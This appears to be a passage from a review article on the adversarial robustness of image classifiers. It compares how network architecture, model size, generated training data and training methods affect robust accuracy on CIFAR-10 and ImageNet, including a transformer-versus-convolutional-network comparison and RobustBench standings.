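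Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as making it shallower. A network with 17 million parameters and a narrow last stage reached 55.0% robust accuracy. Scaling this layout down to 1 million parameters reduced robust accuracy to 50.9%, while scaling it up to 68 million raised it only to 55.4%.

Picking the best of many layouts by their test results exaggerates the benefit, so comparisons on other networks and training methods are more informative. With three training methods, a large WideResNet with the narrow last stage beat a standard one of nearly the same size by 0.9 to 1.6 points under AutoAttack. Similar changes to three other networks gained less than a point but also removed 14% to 62% of their parameters. *RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where its best layout had stages of 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks.

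Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, combined several such findings into design rules for convolutional networks. They used many blocks relative to the width, a short last stage, and first layers that shrink the image more gradually. They also added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to the image's content, and replaced ReLU with SiLU.

The rules raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 30.6% to 39.7% under a ten-step attack at 4/255, with almost no change in the number of parameters. The new depths and widths contributed 3.3 points, the first layers 1.0, the extra blocks 1.5 and SiLU 3.2. Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the standard deviations under this attack were at most 0.31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

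On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller and sometimes shrank as the training data grew. In a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, the rules added 1.9 points without generated images, 1.3 with a million and 0.4 with 50 million. In a WideResNet with 37 million parameters, they added about 3.5 points, with or without a million generated images. A large network trained on plenty of data may already have much of the robustness that a better layout would provide.

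### Parameters, data and compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of network size, data and compute. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. For pictures of a given quality, one of their fitted formulas for the loss is

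$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training samples. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it is lower for more realistic pictures.

Training compute is proportional to network size (*N*) times the number of training samples (*D*), so with fixed compute a larger network has to train on fewer samples. According to the formula, when more compute is available and the images are realistic, it is best to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate. If the images are of poor quality, more of the extra compute should go to a larger network.

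The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to robustness. The previous best network had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% at 8/255. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6%. Because it was smaller, it could train on about three times as many samples. Their best network, trained with more compute on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%.

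The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the study's best network used. An extrapolation over that range could easily be wrong, but a small test with people gave a similar limit.

Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong. Their average accuracy across all the attacked pictures would be 90.5%, assuming they would have classified the others correctly. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Attacks on a robust network with a budget of 8/255 can evidently change what people see, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at this budget.

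### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues objected that these studies often compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer of about 86 million, and that the two had been trained differently. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both adversarially on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

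DeiT-S reached 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.4% for the ResNet-50. Replacing the ResNet's ReLUs with GeLU, the smooth activation that DeiT-S uses, raised the ResNet to 35.5% too. The two networks were still trained with different optimisers and data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). When DeiT-S used the ResNet's training recipe, its robust accuracy under a 100-step attack fell by 8.4 points.

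The activation may also matter less than this result suggests. Peng and colleagues report 35.0% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary ReLUs after multi-step adversarial training, whereas Bai and colleagues had trained with a single-step attack, which takes less compute. The convolutional network's initial disadvantage could therefore have come largely from its training.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, varied the architecture and the training separately. They compared ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of similar size. They also changed the *stem*, the first layers, which turn pixels into features. A patch stem cuts the image into squares and processes each one independently, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small, overlapping filters.

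The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Each column adds a change to the setup in the previous column. Pretraining here means standard training on the same ImageNet images before adversarial training.

| Network and stem | Basic training, 50 epochs | With pretraining | With heavy augmentation | With 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
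| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S, patch | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The changes in training added about 12 to 14 points to every network. The convolutional stem added up to 5 points to the transformer but at most 1 to ConvNeXt. The transformer was ahead by 2.1 points after pretraining alone, but ConvNeXt was ahead by 1.4 points with convolutional stems and the full training, so the ranking of the families depends on the training method.

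Which family is more robust also depends on the attacker's norm. Among larger networks with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points ahead of ViT-B under the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used in training, but ViT-B was 7.2 points ahead under $\ell_2$ attacks, which were not used in training. Singh and colleagues concluded that neither family is the clear winner.

Networks from another group support this conclusion. The group trained a Swin-B transformer and a ConvNeXt-B, each with about 88 million parameters, for 300 epochs with three attack steps per image. Singh and colleagues tested both networks, and Swin-B reached 56.2% and ConvNeXt-B 55.8%.

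Studies of naturally unusual images do not settle the question. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found that neither CNNs nor transformers were clearly better on images that differ from the training data, but those differences were not chosen to fool the network. Designs that help with such images can even make networks more vulnerable to attack. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) recommended patch stems and fewer activation layers for unusual images. For adversarial robustness, however, Peng and colleagues found that convolutional stems were better, and that cutting the activations in each ResNet-50 block from three to one lowered robust accuracy by about 6 points.

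### Changing the resolution at test time

Singh and colleagues trained their networks on images of 224 × 224 pixels and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels. Every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, where it gained 0.2 to 2.2 points at a budget of 4/255. This is surprising because an attacker can change 31% more values in a 256-pixel image than in a 224-pixel one, each by the same amount. Clean accuracy also rose for most of the networks, which probably offset the stronger attack.

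The benefit disappeared with larger images and perturbation budgets. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320, although its clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Singh and colleagues tested the same trained network at every size, so their result provides little evidence about how training at a higher resolution affects vulnerability. The 2026 study of food photographs trained a new network for each size.

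### RobustBench standings

*RobustBench*, the public ranking of robust networks, tests every entry with AutoAttack so that results are comparable. Attacks designed for a particular defence are also welcome, especially where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ranking has 98 CIFAR-10 entries at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024, and 30 ImageNet entries at 4/255. Either progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed since 2024 or fewer researchers are submitting networks.

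The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite in their 2026 review is still the 74% reported by Bartoldson and colleagues. On ImageNet, the most robust network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested was a Swin-L transformer, at 59.6%. The best ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained reached 56.3% at 224 pixels, but it is smaller than Swin-L, so the gap is not evidence that transformers are more robust.

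Small differences in such rankings mean little unless the tests are identical. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened version of AutoAttack and reports figures about half a point above the official ones. This difference is larger than the 0.4 points that Peng's design rules added to the largest WideResNet trained with 50 million generated images.

Rankings also mix the effects of architecture, data and training. This is clearest on CIFAR-10, where many of the leading entries are WideResNets, a design from 2016. A WideResNet with 267 million parameters reached 50.2% after basic adversarial training and 70.7% with an improved method and 50 million generated images. Nearly all of this progress came without a change of architecture.

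### Architecture compared with data and training

The next table compares gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Within each row, the test images and budget are the same.

| Change | Data set | Gain in points | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower last stage, about 67 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.6 to 1.6 | Almost nothing |
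| Peng's design rules, 267 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 to 1.9 | Almost nothing |
| 50 million generated pictures instead of 1 million | CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | Amount of training |
| 500,000 extra pictures | CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | Training method |
| Peng's design rules, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 9.2 | Almost nothing |
| About three times as many parameters, ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 6.9 | Compute |
| Pretraining, augmentation and longer training | ImageNet | 11.5 to 13.7 | Compute |

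On CIFAR-10, extra data helped much more than a better layout at the same size. Architecture mattered more on ImageNet, where redesigning the ResNet-50 gained almost as much as the full set of training changes did for newer networks. Much of that gain is probably due to the age of the ResNet-50's design, since modern transformers and convolutional networks of similar size differ far less from each other.

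Size also made more difference on ImageNet, where tripling ConvNeXt's parameters gained 6.9 points. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the parameters of the network with the narrow last stage gained only 0.4 points under a 20-step attack. This fits the law of robustness, because ImageNet has more images and probably a higher effective dimension. But ImageNet also has a hundred times as many categories, and the larger ConvNeXt was 6.2 points more accurate on clean images, so part of its gain came from better classification rather than greater stability.

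The effect of a training method depends on the network, so the gains cannot be added together. After pretraining, heavy augmentation added about 5 points to ConvNeXt-T but almost nothing to ViT-S, which benefited more from longer training. Training both networks with the same recipe can therefore favour the one it suits better, but tuning the recipe for each network makes it harder to attribute the result to architecture alone.
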